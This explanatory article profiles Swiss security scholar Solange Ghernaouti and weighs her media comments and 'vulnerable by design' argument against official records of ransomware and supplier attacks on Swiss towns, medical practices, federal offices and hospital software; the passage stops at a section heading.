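# Solange Ghernaouti on ransomware and cyberattacks against Swiss companies, hospitals and administrations

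## Solange Ghernaouti and the Swiss setting

Solange Ghernaouti is a French-Swiss computer scientist who taught computer security at the University of Lausanne (UNIL) from 1987 to 2024. French-language media in Switzerland often ask her to explain cyberattacks. Many of these involve ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring it. Criminal groups have used it against Swiss companies, medical practices and municipalities. They have also obtained federal administration data through a supplier attack, which reaches an organisation's data through a company that works for it. Ghernaouti attributes such events partly to victims' mistakes, but also to digital technology itself, which she describes as "vulnerable by design", meaning that vendors sell it with weaknesses built in and leave users to protect it afterwards.

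Ghernaouti received a doctorate in computing and telecommunications from the University of Paris VI in 1986. She joined HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business school, at 28 and became its first woman professor. In *A pioneer of cyberspace*, a portrait for the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, Brocard (2017) writes that she designed telecommunications networks before working on their security, and that her projects covered the philosophical, social, economic and political aspects of security as well as technology and risk management. In 2001 she co-founded a Lausanne teaching programme on law, crime and the security of new technologies, which became a master's degree five years later.

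That range probably explains much of the demand for her. A journalist covering a hacked town hall needs someone who can explain in plain French how intruders get in and who should have stopped them. UNIL calls her an expert whom the media frequently consult on cybersecurity and cybercrime in its announcement of her departure, *Solange Ghernaouti honored* (2024). She also writes a good deal for the general public. Since 2018 she has kept a blog on the website of the daily newspaper *Le Temps*, and her short book on cybercrime as an instrument of power won a prize at the International Cybersecurity Forum.

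At Lausanne she founded a small team, the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group. In 2015 hackers, apparently from the Islamic State, broke into the group's website. She told Brocard that the attack, which did not involve ransomware, had taught her something about security from the victim's side.

Ghernaouti retired from the University of Lausanne after 37 years and gave her honorary lecture on 3 December 2024. Al Mohaize (2026) calls her an emeritus professor in *Penser la cybersécurité à l'heure de l'IA agentique*, a student's report of a talk she gave that February. Older profiles that are still online, such as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Prof. Solange Ghernaouti*, list her and her research group at the university. Broadcasters who introduced her as a serving professor in 2021 or 2023 were right, but that description is now out of date.

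Ghernaouti also has, or at least had, a business interest in the field. Her lecture slides, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, list her as a founding associate of Heptagone Digital Risk Management & Security, a firm in Geneva. According to *Alain Sevilla* (2023), a lecturer biography published by the French engineering school CESI, Sevilla left the French gendarmerie as a colonel in December 2014 to found Heptagone, where he runs security audits, investigations and digital forensics, the recovery of traces from computers for use as evidence. Organisations buy these services to prevent attacks or investigate them afterwards. So when Ghernaouti tells Swiss organisations to take security more seriously, she is speaking about a market in which she has had a stake. Her GCSP profile calls her an "independent security advisor", and the word "independent" should be read with that stake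 in mind.

Her commercial interest does not make her advice wrong, and some of what she says is unlikely to bring in business. In the same slides, Ghernaouti argues that appeals for digital trust help an industry impose new uses of technology faster than anyone can secure them. Readers can check her practical advice against that of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a federal office that sells no services.

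### How a ransomware attack works

A system's attack surface is every point at which someone could try to enter it, such as the login page for staff who work from home, the webmail server, or the connection through which an outside technician maintains the accounting software. The NCSC's *Ransomware gangs are still very active in Switzerland* (2023), a bulletin issued after a run of attacks on Swiss companies, names unprotected systems and software flaws as the usual entry points. A stolen password is enough to get in if a remote login requires nothing else, so the NCSC wants two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) on all remote access, including suppliers' access. It also tells companies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 24 hours and to switch off or isolate software that its maker no longer supports.

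One infected computer is rarely worth a large ransom, so the intruders spread through the network. They search the machine for stored passwords, use these to log in to other computers, and try to take over an administrator's account. With that account, they can reach the file servers, turn off protective software and find the backups. This stage may take hours or weeks, during which the organisation works normally and may notice nothing.

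Next, the attackers copy whatever looks valuable to their own computers. Then they encrypt the victim's files with a key that they keep. If they do this competently, nobody can decrypt the files without the key. Staff arrive to find documents that will not open and a note with payment instructions.

According to the NCSC, attackers take a company's turnover into account when setting the ransom, and fairly often ask for millions. Federal specialists warned about the same threat in February 2020, after dealing with more than a dozen cases within a few weeks. The demands in those cases started at several tens of thousands of francs and sometimes reached millions.

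If a victim refuses to pay, the attackers threaten to publish the copied data, usually on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can visit only with special software. Specialists call it double extortion when attackers copy data before encrypting it and then threaten to publish it. When the companies behind the NCSC's 2023 bulletin did not give in to the demands, the gangs published their data.

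Backups solve only part of this problem. Security specialists distinguish the availability of data (the owner can use it) from its confidentiality (nobody else can read it). Ghernaouti sets out both in her slides, along with integrity (nobody has altered it). Encryption by attackers makes data unavailable, but a medical practice with a recent, intact copy of its patient files can wipe its computers, reinstall them and load the copy without needing the attackers' key. The copy has to be out of the intruders' reach, because an intruder with an administrator's account can open a backup drive as easily as any other. The NCSC therefore recommends that companies physically disconnect the backup medium after each run and keep at least two generations of copies, so that an older one survives if the latest contains damaged files.

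None of this protects confidentiality, because the attackers still have their copies of the diagnoses after the practice restores its files. Paying is a poor remedy too, because the victim cannot verify that the attackers have deleted the data as promised. The NCSC advises against paying in any case, since it says ransoms finance the next attacks. Patients cannot change their medical history after a leak as they could a password. Protecting them means acting before the attackers copy the data, by making it harder to break in, noticing intruders while they are still moving about, or storing less data.

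Backups are part of what officials and security specialists call resilience, the ability to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore the rest afterwards. A hospital has some resilience if it can admit patients with paper forms for three days while its computers are down. But a gang may have stolen its records, so an organisation can recover well from an attack and still fail the people whose data it held.

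According to the NCSC, the right measures would prevent even very complex attacks "relatively easily", but many Swiss companies apply them only partly or not at all. It had published the same recommendations in 2020. That diagnosis puts the fault mainly with the victims, whereas "vulnerable by design" puts a good share of it with the makers of the technology. Both can be true of the same attack if a vendor ships a flawed product and a company fails to install the patch for months after its release.

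### Who is responsible for security in Switzerland

Switzerland has no central authority that secures everyone's computers. The country consists of a federal state (the Confederation), 26 cantons with wide powers, and some 2,000 municipalities. In the NCSC's *National Cyberstrategy (NCS)* (2023), the Federal Council, the national government, makes each of these responsible for protecting its own services. Companies also "remain responsible for their own protection", and state help supplements what they can buy on the market.

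This reflects a principle that the NCSC calls the subsidiary role of the state. The state steps in only if an attack or a weakness seriously threatens the welfare of society and private actors cannot or will not deal with it. It may then give support, offer incentives or regulate, in consultation with those concerned. The strategy also assumes that full protection is impossible, so it aims for a level of risk the country can accept.

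At federal level the work falls into three domains. The NCSC handles civilian cybersecurity, the intelligence service and the army handle cyberdefence, and police and prosecutors pursue the criminals, mainly at cantonal level. Each canton also decides how to organise its own security. In 2020 the cantonal justice and police directors adopted a non-binding model in which one official coordinates the work under a political committee.

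The Federal Council made the NCSC a federal office on 1 January 2024 and moved it to the defence department, with Florian Schütz as director. Its abbreviation is OFCS in French and BACS in German. The NCSC warns the public, receives incident reports, analyses threats and provides help, mainly to operators of critical infrastructure. These are organisations whose failure would seriously harm the country, such as hospitals, energy suppliers and public authorities. Much of the NCSC's work is sharing information. The Cyber Security Hub, a platform for such exchanges, had more than 1,600 member organisations in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Switzerland advances National Cyberstrategy implementation*.

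When the Federal Council created the new office, it left supervision with the authorities of each sector. Regulators of licensed industries still decide what security to require, and the NCSC provides them with expertise.

If a gang steals a municipality's register of residents from the small company that runs its computers, the municipality is responsible for its own services and the company for its own defences. The cantonal police look for the thieves. The NCSC can advise the victims and warn the company's other customers, but it will not have inspected the company beforehand and will not rebuild the register. A resident who asks which of the four should have prevented the theft may well get a different answer from each. Journalists in French-speaking Switzerland tend to put that question to someone outside these bodies, often Ghernaouti.

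Recent legislation has adjusted this division of labour without overturning it. Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report a cyberattack to the NCSC within 24 hours of discovering it. In its draft of the amendment that introduced this duty, the Swiss government applied only a handful of the Information Security Act's articles to operators the Act did not already cover, and left it to sector laws to extend the rest to them. A later bill would let the government intervene when an operator of critical systems buys equipment from a supplier the government considers a security risk. The government still stressed that operators remain responsible for the security of their systems, according to Digitec's *New draft law*, an article in the online retailer's magazine.

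### What her statements and the official records can show

Ghernaouti often comments on an attack within hours of the news, when the victim itself may not know how the intruders got in. She has not examined the victim's computers, so she reasons from earlier cases, and an editor chooses a few sentences from a longer conversation. Her comments are good evidence of what she thinks the public should understand about such attacks, but weak evidence about the cause of a particular breach unless facts that come out later support them. Even then, a remark general enough to fit any attack deserves little credit for being right.

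In her books and lectures, Ghernaouti has room to define terms and defend a position. Her main book, *Cybersécurité*, is a textbook for practitioners and students. In the foreword to the seventh edition, she says that it covers risk analysis, cybercrime, governance and day-to-day security management (Ghernaouti, 2022). The eighth edition has 416 pages (Ghernaouti, 2025). An argument that she repeats over several editions is more surely her settled view than an answer she gives on the evening news, but it is still a general argument and does not establish what went wrong at a given Swiss company.

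Laws and official figures are sources independent of Ghernaouti. A law sets out what an operator must do but doesn't show whether the operator does it. The NCSC's statistics count only reported incidents, so they miss companies that pay a ransom without reporting the attack. A rise in the count after April 2025 could mean more attacks, or only that operators had begun to obey the reporting duty.

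## Her comments on particular attacks

Ghernaouti's most visible comments on individual attacks have been on RTS, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Switzerland. Many RTS items with academics appear on Avis d'expert·e·s, a website that grew out of a collaboration between Swiss universities, RTS and its Italian-language counterpart, RSI. Two of her listings there concern attacks on Swiss organisations, *Swiss Scientific Computing Center shut down by cyberattack* (2020) and *After Neuchâtel, other doctors in French-speaking Switzerland could be affected* (2022). Each gives a title, a date and a short summary in an editor's words, so the listings are good evidence that she spoke about an attack on a certain day but do not record what she said.

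### Lugano, 2020

In May 2020 an attack brought the national supercomputing centre in Lugano to a standstill. The centre belongs to ETH Zurich, and in 2017 RTS had described its Piz Daint machine as the third most powerful computer in the world. Ghernaouti appeared in an item on RTS's midday news on 16 May, when federal specialists were still investigating, according to the summary on Avis d'expert·e·s. The summary does not mention a ransom or stolen data, but the centre had certainly lost availability, since researchers could not use the computer.

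Whether Ghernaouti suggested a cause is unknown, so there is nothing to compare with the specialists' later findings.

RTS also reported an attack on the watchmaker Swatch Group, which shut down several computer systems as a precaution. The shutdown disrupted "certain activities", and the company said it would file a criminal complaint against persons unknown. The Avis d'expert·e·s listing, *Swatch Group victim of cyber attack*, is undated and names no expert, so it does not show that Ghernaouti commented on the attack.

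### Rolle and Montreux, 2021

Rolle, a small town on Lake Geneva, detected a ransomware attack on 30 May 2021 and acknowledged it publicly in August. Its chief administrator, Monique Choulat Pugnale, told the newspaper *24 heures* that this was "a weak attack" on email servers that held no sensitive municipal data. The town also said it had restored all the information from backups.

On 25 August *Le Temps* published a very different account, which the news agency AFP summarised in SecurityWeek's *Hack Exposes Personal Data of Entire Swiss Town*. A security specialist had found thousands of the town's documents on the dark web in only 30 minutes. The newspaper's journalists saw spreadsheets listing every inhabitant's name, address, date of birth and social security number, along with permit details for foreign residents and, in some cases, religion. Other files contained pupils' grades, the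 names of children who had caught Covid-19, appraisals of municipal employees and some criminal records. AFP put the population at about 5,400, but *Personal Data and docs of Swiss town Rolle available* (Paganini, 2021) put it at 6,200.

That evening the town admitted that it had underestimated the attack and shown "a certain naivete" about the dark web. It had earlier offered reassurance partly because of the backups, but the thieves still had their own copies and posted thousands of files after their ransom demands failed.

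RTS broadcast a debate with Ghernaouti, "Is cybersecurity a utopia?", on 2 September, eight days after the town's admission. The participants probably mentioned Rolle, but the entry on Avis d'expert·e·s gives only the title, the date and her name. No comment in which she names Rolle has come to light.

On 10 October the authorities in Montreux discovered an attack on their databases. A spokesperson for the regional security association said the attack was one to two weeks old at most. The association set up a crisis unit with the cantonal police and called in federal, cantonal and private specialists. RTS compared the attack to the one on Rolle, but in the first days nobody could say whether the intruders had taken any data, according to Swissinfo's *Hackers target the Swiss town of Montreux*.

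Both towns are in the canton of Vaud, whose infrastructure minister, Nuria Gorrite, discussed the two attacks in an interview with Seydtaghia (2022) for *Le Temps*. Cantonal specialists had gone to both towns to help restore the computers, protect the systems and manage the crisis. This was emergency help, since the job of the canton's five-person cybersecurity centre was to protect the canton's own data. Gorrite said the attack on Rolle had shown how poorly prepared some municipalities were.

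She did not say how the intruders got in. In the same newspaper, Philippe Oechslin, who runs the security firm Objectif Sécurité, blamed the great majority of intrusions on the weaknesses in remote access that the NCSC also names, and on workstations that email attachments can still infect. He was not speaking specifically about Rolle or Montreux.

She appeared on RTS again on 6 December 2021, two months after the discovery in Montreux. The broadcast is listed among those related to Avis d'expert·e·s' *Cyber-attacks* (2019). Its title, "Parliament to tackle the problem of cyber attacks", suggests a conversation about federal politics but doesn't show whether Montreux was also discussed.

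### Neuchâtel and the health sector, 2022

Hackers stole patient data from medical practices in the canton of Neuchâtel in early 2022. Ghernaouti commented on the theft during the evening television news on 31 March, in an item that RTS summarised as being about "massive hacking of medical data". According to the item's title, other doctors in French-speaking Switzerland could also suffer leaks.

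That warning may have come from Ghernaouti, the reporter or whoever wrote the title. One more theft from a practice anywhere between Geneva and the Jura, at any later date, would have made it true.

In a talk in Bern on 20 September 2022, *Cybersécurité & Dispositifs médicaux*, Ghernaouti (2022) treats the connected medical device as one part of a system that also includes patients, carers, medical records, robots, and administrative and pharmaceutical software. She argues that such devices enlarge the attack surface and that their security varies and is often low. She names errors and breakdowns as well as malice among the sources of risk. She lists possible harm first to patients' lives and health, then to the proper working of services, reputation and medical confidentiality.

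For a practice in Neuchâtel, the obvious loss was the last item on that list. The slides are mostly about something worse, a failure that affects the patient's treatment. She also asked her audience questions that a leak of medical files makes pressing, such as who owns health data and whether patients have given explicit and informed consent. But the slides do not mention Neuchâtel or any hospital that criminals had attacked, and no comment by her on a particular attack against a Swiss hospital has been found.

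### Xplain, 2023

The Swiss company Xplain supplies software for internal security. Its federal customers included the police office (fedpol), the justice office, the customs and border office, the military police and the State Secretariat for Migration. In late May 2023 a criminal group calling itself Play attacked Xplain with ransomware and used double extortion. Xplain informed the NCSC and filed a complaint with the Bern cantonal police. It refused to pay, in agreement with prosecutors and the Confederation.

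On 8 June the NCSC announced that operational federal data could be among the stolen files, some of which were already on the dark web (NCSC, *Federal Administration also impacted by Xplain hack*, 2023). Play published the main batch of stolen data on 14 June. Two weeks later the government set up a crisis staff from several departments to coordinate the response and propose measures (Conseil fédéral, *Cyberattaque contre l'entreprise Xplain*, 2023).

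At first nobody in Bern knew whose data had leaked. Downloading the data took several days because the connection was slow and kept breaking off. Once unpacked, it came to 146,623 files totalling 431 gigabytes. The NCSC (OFCS in French) then had to sort the files. Its *Rapport concernant les analyses de données effectuées après la cyberattaque* (2024) describes this work in detail.

The analysts counted "objects" rather than files, because an email can contain a document that in turn contains a picture. Software removed duplicates and recognised standard program files by comparing their digital fingerprints with reference lists. The reviewers then read the remaining documents, about 65,000. A second person checked the doubtful ones, roughly a tenth. Nine NCSC employees and 27 volunteers from ten federal offices spent about 1,000 hours on this.

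| Objects in the data that Play published | Number |
|---|---|
| All objects, including duplicates | 1,295,862 |
| Relevant to the federal administration | about 65,000 |
| Owned by the federal administration | 9,040 |
| Federal objects with sensitive content | 5,182 |
| of which personal data | 4,779 |
| of which technical information | 278 |
| of which classified information | 121 |
| of which passwords and other access data | 4 |

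Xplain owned nearly three quarters of the relevant objects, and the cantons owned another 6,200. The justice and police department owned 95% of the federal objects. The reviewers found 84 objects classified as "internal", 37 as "confidential" and none as "secret".

An object counted as personal data even if it contained only a name or a telephone number, so many of the 4,779 objects may be harmless. A spreadsheet counted as one object however many people it listed, so the total does not show how many people the leak affected. The reviewers used only automated checks and keyword searches on two backup files from Xplain's servers, which together held 260 gigabytes.

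Another worry was that Play might be holding back some of the data. The group had claimed to have 907 gigabytes, a figure it corrected to 600 in February 2024. To find out what had not been published, federal offices compared backup copies of the data Xplain had held for them with the data on the dark web. Fedpol found 39% of its files there, the justice office 24%, and the migration secretariat only three of 178.

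The analysts found no pattern in what was missing, with one exception. Play had removed Russian copies of a sheet that tells people under arrest about their rights, but had left the versions in other languages. The OFCS report attributes this to self-protection, since Russian criminal groups are known to avoid references to Russia that might interest their own authorities. Play had missed Russian copies inside compressed archives, which suggests that it had only skimmed the stolen data. The NCSC judged the risk of further publication to be low, which seems reasonable, though the comparison could not prove that Play had kept nothing.

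On 23 August 2023, the government ordered an administrative inquiry into why Xplain, a software supplier, had real police files, and gave the job to a law firm, Oberson Abels. The firm reported on 28 March 2024 as the Organe chargé de l'enquête administrative, in *Enquête administrative « Fuite de données »* (2024). It looked for "productive data", meaning real data from federal information systems rather than test or anonymised data, and found three main ways such data had reached Xplain.

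Xplain's employees had federal email accounts for their work with the offices and used them to forward some of the material to their company addresses. One spreadsheet from September 2020 contained details of criminal investigations and requests for legal assistance. An email from May 2018 had attachments with classified information about members of the Swiss government and foreign officials. In at least one case, an Xplain employee had very probably extracted data from a fedpol system himself.

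Data also reached Xplain through federal support staff. When a user reported a fault, they passed the request on to Xplain or put it on a shared server without removing or blacking out the real data in it. A video sent with one such request in December 2014 showed the names and addresses of suspects, witnesses, lawyers and investigators in a criminal case. Xplain's software also had an error-reporting function that could send data along with a request for help, and screenshots of identity documents left federal systems this way. One office noticed the problem, but the others do not seem to have heard about it.

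Finally, federal employees who were developing, testing or migrating software sent Xplain real data as part of that work.

Oberson Abels considered these transfers isolated within the whole correspondence between Xplain and the offices, but added that a single transfer can give outsiders a large volume of sensitive data. A list of Interpol notices sent to Xplain in September 2021 had more than 1,000 rows. The inquiry's examples of such transfers go back to 2011. Some of the data that the investigators traced to Xplain never appeared on the dark web, so the leak revealed only part of what the company had received.

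The investigators found that no procedure governed the extraction and emailing of such data, and in particular that no rule required a second person to approve each step. No technical barrier stopped the emails, and the staff who handled the data lacked training. On information security, the inquiry found that the Confederation had partly met its legal duties to choose Xplain carefully and instruct it properly, but had not met its duty to supervise it. On the protection of personal data, it had met none of these three duties.

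In the investigators' view, several circumstances made this easier but did not cause it. The offices underestimated the risk from suppliers, disagreed about who was responsible for security and had too few resources for it. They also depended on Xplain, and the relationship was based mainly on trust.

Third parties had no obligation to cooperate with the inquiry, the federal data protection commissioner refused to hand over documents, and the investigators had no legal means of tracing former employees. They could not rule out that federal data had reached Xplain through other channels. Their mandate did not call for a technical examination of computer systems, and the NCSC's analysis did not cover the reasons for the leak. The two documents therefore explain well how federal data reached Xplain, but not how Play broke into the company.

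Searches for Ghernaouti's name together with Xplain's find no reaction from her to the attack, although her blog at *Le Temps* or the archives of *24 heures* and the *Tribune de Genève* may well contain one. On 15 October 2023, four months after Play published the data, RTS broadcast an item with her and Sylvain Pasini, a professor of computer security at the engineering school HEIG-VD. Avis d'expert·e·s' *Sylvain Pasini* lists the item as "Hackers the code has changed", a title too general to show whether it covered Xplain. Her general writings do not establish her opinion on the attack.

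### Radix, 2025

Two years later, an attack on an outside body again put federal data at risk. The clients of the Radix Foundation, a non-profit that promotes health, included several federal offices. Criminals stole and encrypted the foundation's data, then published it on the dark web. Radix contacted the NCSC, which began to establish which offices and data were affected, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government affected by cyberattack on health foundation*.

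The NCSC stressed that the attackers had never entered federal systems, because Radix had no direct access to them. That was true but only moderately reassuring, since the Xplain case had already shown that a federal office can lose control of a file by sending it to someone else, however well it protects its own network.

### Comments made before the facts are in

The official explanation of the Xplain leak came ten months after the attack, from investigators who could question federal staff and read their emails. Ghernaouti had no comparable information when she spoke about Lugano on the midday news, but she could still choose what to emphasize.

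On 17 January 2023, RTS used a sentence of hers in a title, which Avis d'expert·e·s renders as "The more connected we are, the more vulnerable we are". It shows that she worries more about society's growing dependence on networks than about the carelessness of any one victim. That dependence would only partly explain Play's attack on Xplain four months later. It took an inquiry to find that federal employees had sent real data to Xplain and that their offices had not properly supervised the supplier.

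## Why she thinks organisations are so exposed

Ghernaouti's comments on particular attacks draw on a general argument that she has made, with changes of emphasis, since at least 2015. She argues that organisations depend on more and more connected technology, that its makers sell it with weaknesses, and that criminals have made a business of exploiting them. Managers, she says, think about security late and leave it to technicians. She concludes that attacks will continue and that society is poorly equipped to withstand them. She makes this argument across textbooks, essays, slides and interviews, and some parts of it have much better support than others.

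### Dependence and connection

In *Au-delà de la cybersécurité des défis civilisationnels*, Ghernaouti (2021) writes that society keeps developing through digital technology without questioning the new dependencies this creates. She argues that carrying on as usual makes a country more fragile, and that at worst it could collapse without an adversary. The essay, published that May by the French forum CyberCercle, is mostly about ecology. She brings up cyberattacks because an attack on a chemical plant or a water treatment works can also harm the environment. In another essay on ecology from the same year, *Le numérique doit réduire son empreinte environnementale*, she similarly says that Switzerland should not try to make up a supposed digital lag with ever more computing and telecommunications, because these make society more dependent and vulnerable.

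A town that keeps its register of residents only on a server cannot issue certificates when the server is down, so its dependence on the server makes an attack more damaging. If the town also lets staff connect to the server from home, a successful attack becomes more likely because attackers can target the login page. In her textbook *Cybersécurité*, Ghernaouti rates each threat separately for likelihood and damage. She writes that a moderately damaging attack that is likely to happen deserves more attention than a terrible one with a tiny chance of happening.

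Ghernaouti also worries about failures that spread from one system to another. In slides from October 2023, she points out that digital systems need electricity and the electricity supply now needs digital systems. The same slides list hospitals and water distribution as services that an attack on the energy sector would affect. Even a hospital with a good plan for working without its computers may be in trouble if the power or water also fails.

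Connection gives attackers something to aim at, but an organisation's vulnerability also depends on what it spends on defence. Ghernaouti's sentence "The more connected we are, the more vulnerable we are", which RTS used as a title in January 2023, is therefore too simple as a rule about individual organisations. Banks are about as connected as any business, but Pascal Lamia said in December 2015 that they had protected their computers very well. Lamia headed Melani, a federal service that advised operators of critical infrastructure, and was speaking to *Technoscope*, a Swiss magazine for young people. He was more worried about hospitals, which had many networked devices with uneven protection and were under heavy pressure to cut costs. He thought small and medium-sized companies were at even greater risk because they usually lacked the means to protect themselves.

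### Weaknesses in the products

Ghernaouti writes in the textbook that computer systems are vulnerable because of flaws and security defects in their design. She repeats the idea in *Cybercriminalité* (2023), a book on digital crime for readers who are neither lawyers nor engineers. Its section on connected objects has one heading that translates as "insecurity by design" and another to the effect that anything that can be connected to the internet can be hacked.

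In an interview in the same issue of *Technoscope* as Lamia's remarks, Ghernaouti said that even careful users have no control over flaws in the systems they use, and she wanted the large internet companies to deal with them. In her 2023 slides, she calls digital products black boxes and asks who really controls them throughout their life. She also says the market for vulnerabilities is doing well and mentions zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a patch. Even a hospital that installs every update promptly is still exposed to attacks through zero-days.

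Ghernaouti blames the continued sale of such products on the pace at which the industry imposes new uses, and on business models that depend on people being connected all the time. Even at a slower pace, vendors would have a simpler commercial reason to keep selling them, since they are paid when they sell the software and most of the cost of a flaw falls on the medical practice or town hall that bought it.

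In her longer account, Ghernaouti leaves a good deal of the blame with the organisations that run the systems. The phrase "vulnerable by design" suits a short interview, but it makes her sound harder on vendors than she is. Directly under her sentence about design, the textbook lists examples, including poor system management, careless users and the limits of security products. Several of these have nothing to do with the manufacturer.

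### A trade in attacks

*Cybercriminalité* has a chapter on black markets. One heading is "Crimeware as a service", which means selling or renting attack tools to criminals who could not build them. The book also covers the people around the attackers, such as intermediaries, mercenaries, money mules and "script kiddies", beginners who run other people's programs. Ghernaouti writes that criminals use computing much as legitimate businesses do, to improve their performance. They act at a distance, behind several technical intermediaries and often from another country. In 2015 she called the police "almost powerless" against them, because traces are easy to erase and some victims are too ashamed to come forward.

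Good independent evidence supports this part of the argument. *Anatomie des attaques de rançongiciel récentes* (2020), a presentation by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, describes the division of labour in ransomware. Expert groups supply the tools and infrastructure, and sometimes launder the money. Others sell stolen accounts and access to networks they have broken into. The buyers deploy the ransomware, and negotiators press the victim to pay. The agency found people of every skill level in this business.

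This helps explain why a gang would attack a town as small as Rolle. According to ANSSI, victims have no typical profile. Attackers choose them based on available access and likely profit, and some gangs go after organisations similar to those that have already paid. A small municipality can therefore become a target simply because someone is selling a working password, even if nobody involved had heard of the town before.

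### Security as a technical matter

Ghernaouti says that controlling computer security is above all a question of management. Firewalls and encryption do little good without procedures for configuring and using them. Buying more tools with no plan can even slow down an organisation's computers without giving it the protection it needs. She says that antivirus software, for example, detects only known viruses. That is too sweeping, because some products also look for suspicious behaviour, but it is a fair warning to managers who think antivirus software is enough.

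The textbook's list of what makes software secure in use includes the choice of suppliers and subcontractors, and contracts that commit them to accept responsibility. The Xplain case illustrates this better than it illustrates "vulnerable by design", because the federal offices sent the company real data and then failed to supervise it, and even perfect software would not have stopped an employee from emailing a spreadsheet.

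She also writes that a digital environment is only as secure as its weakest link, and that organisations can no longer defend a closed perimeter. On this view, defenders have to protect every entrance because an intruder needs only one. The weakest-link claim is too absolute, because a network divided into well-separated parts can confine an intruder to the first machine, though many networks are not divided this well.

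### Why she expects attacks to recur

ARCSI, a French association of reservists in cryptography and information security, advertised an online lecture by Ghernaouti for 19 September 2022 on whether cybersecurity can be effective. She gives a guarded answer in that year's edition of the textbook. She writes that to speak of resilience is to admit that nobody can prevent all incidents and that cyberspace is "fragile, unstable and potentially hostile". She does not give up on prevention, because in her view being ready to survive an attack cannot make up for the lack of a national and international response to cybercrime.

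Her forecast that attacks will recur follows from her other points. If products keep arriving with new flaws, and attackers can buy access cheaply and rarely face arrest, attacks will continue even if each organisation gets somewhat better at defending itself. *Cybersicherheit im Gesundheitssektor* (Bayerlein, Bendiek and colleagues, 2026) cites a European database that recorded 351 significant cyberattacks on health institutions between 2022 and 2025. This count fits her forecast, but it doesn't show which of her reasons matters most, and almost anyone in the field would have predicted more attacks.

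These premises are not enough to support her view that resilience is weak, because an organisation can be very exposed and still recover quickly. When *Technoscope* asked in 2015 whether Switzerland was well prepared, Ghernaouti answered "not really" and said that resources and concrete measures were lacking. This was an expert's impression, now more than ten years old, and she gave no figures on how long Swiss organisations took to restore their services.

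### From personal data to a whole society

The title of the 2015 interview follows the same pattern as the 2023 RTS title, but in it vulnerability grows with the personal data people disclose. At that time she advised individuals to put as little as possible online, and said she used the internet only for work, avoided social media and bought nothing online. By 2021 she was asking the whole country for restraint, under the name of digital sobriety, and her reasons had grown to include the climate and natural resources. Some of the difference is surely due to the audience, since the 2015 interview was aimed at teenagers.

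Two of Ghernaouti's views have hardly changed. She thinks users cannot repair the systems they depend on, and she doubts that the companies that can will do so unprompted. In the CyberCercle essay, she says self-regulation by suppliers and goodwill among users may not be enough. She is discussing the environment there, but adds that the same applies to other fields.

She has also become more inclined to talk about collapse. Avis d'expert·e·s lists an RTS item with her from February 2023 about the novel *OFF*, which centres on the fragility of the digital world. In her slides from October 2023, she says that technological crises are not just bad luck, by which she means that people cause them through choices they could have made differently. When a town hall is hacked, those choices could as easily be the mayor's as the vendor's.

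### The NCSC's more hopeful account

The NCSC complains that Swiss companies neglect known precautions they could take now. A medical practice, for example, can switch on two-factor authentication this week. Ghernaouti traces the problem further back, to the makers of the technology and the governments that let them sell it, and changing what they do takes years.

The disagreement is partly about what "can be hacked" means. Ghernaouti is right that a determined attacker can probably get into any connected system. But the NCSC observes that ransomware gangs usually want money for little effort, so a company can deter them without being impossible to break into, as long as breaking in is more trouble than it is worth. This is less comforting for an organisation with unusually valuable data, because a gang may be willing to spend more time on it.

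*Cyber Threat Overview 2022* (2023), by the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, lends the NCSC some support with a chapter headed "The same weaknesses are still being exploited", because better upkeep would achieve little if attackers needed a new flaw each time. But the NCSC's bulletin gives no figures on how many of the attacks its measures would have stopped. Whether companies can prevent attacks "relatively easily", as the NCSC puts it, also depends on the staff and money available. BDO/DKI (2025), a study of German hospitals by an audit firm and a hospital research institute, found that one hospital in five had suffered a cyberattack in the previous three years. It attributed hospitals' often inadequate defences partly to a shortage of both.

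The NCSC's measures also differ in how closely they relate to software design. Two-factor authentication stops many intruders who have a stolen password, however well or badly the software is made. A security patch usually corrects the maker's own mistake, but under the NCSC's 24-hour deadline it is the customer who has to act quickly, even if that customer is a medical practice with two doctors and no technician.

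If all towns buy much the same software, a missing patch or a reused password can explain why one is attacked and its neighbour is not, whereas flaws in the software cannot. But if, as the NCSC says, many companies repeatedly fail to apply its advice, carelessness is unlikely to explain every case. Either the advice is too demanding for small organisations or the products should come with safer settings.

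### Three hospital information systems

Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) carried out a detailed technical security analysis of three hospital information systems it considered essential to Swiss hospitals. These systems hold patients' records and pass information between departments, so doctors and nurses depend on them all day. NTC's *Summarischer Bericht KIS* (2025) reports serious flaws in all three. The testers found more than 40 weaknesses of medium to high severity and rated three of them at the highest level of criticality. By the time of the report, the makers had started to fix the serious flaws.

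GObugfree's summary *Cyber security in healthcare* lists outdated architecture, weak encryption and insufficient separation between systems as the main problems. According to the summary, testers could take over some of the systems completely within hours. GObugfree sells security services and so has an interest in alarming hospitals, but the problems it lists are the kind Ghernaouti means by "vulnerable by design", since a hospital's technicians cannot rewrite the encryption in a product they have bought.

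Three systems are too few to show how common such flaws are in hospital software, let alone in municipal accounting software, and NTC picked them for their importance, not at random. Their importance also makes the flaws more serious, since the same flaw may be present in every hospital that runs the product. The study found ways an attacker could do harm, but did not show that a ransomware gang had used them. How easily a gang could reach the flaws would depend on each hospital's network, and once a maker releases a patch, the hospital still has to install it. The findings therefore support Ghernaouti on where the weaknesses come from, but the NCSC's advice remains as necessary as before.

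A project by the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, found medical practices with poor protection against malware, inadequate patching and missing backups, according to heise online's *BSI studies reveal patchy IT security in healthcare*. The BSI later examined the software that practices, hospitals and nursing services use, and found missing encryption, insecure logins and weaknesses in the architecture. A practice could therefore have had both poorly maintained systems and flawed software.

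Another BSI study examined two hospital information systems. One of them protected stored login details with RC4, an outdated encryption method, according to heise online's *BSI study*. The maker was responsible for that weakness. The investigators also found trivial passwords that gave extensive access to read and change data. Either the maker or the hospital may have set such passwords, and either could have replaced them.

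## What she asks of operators and the state

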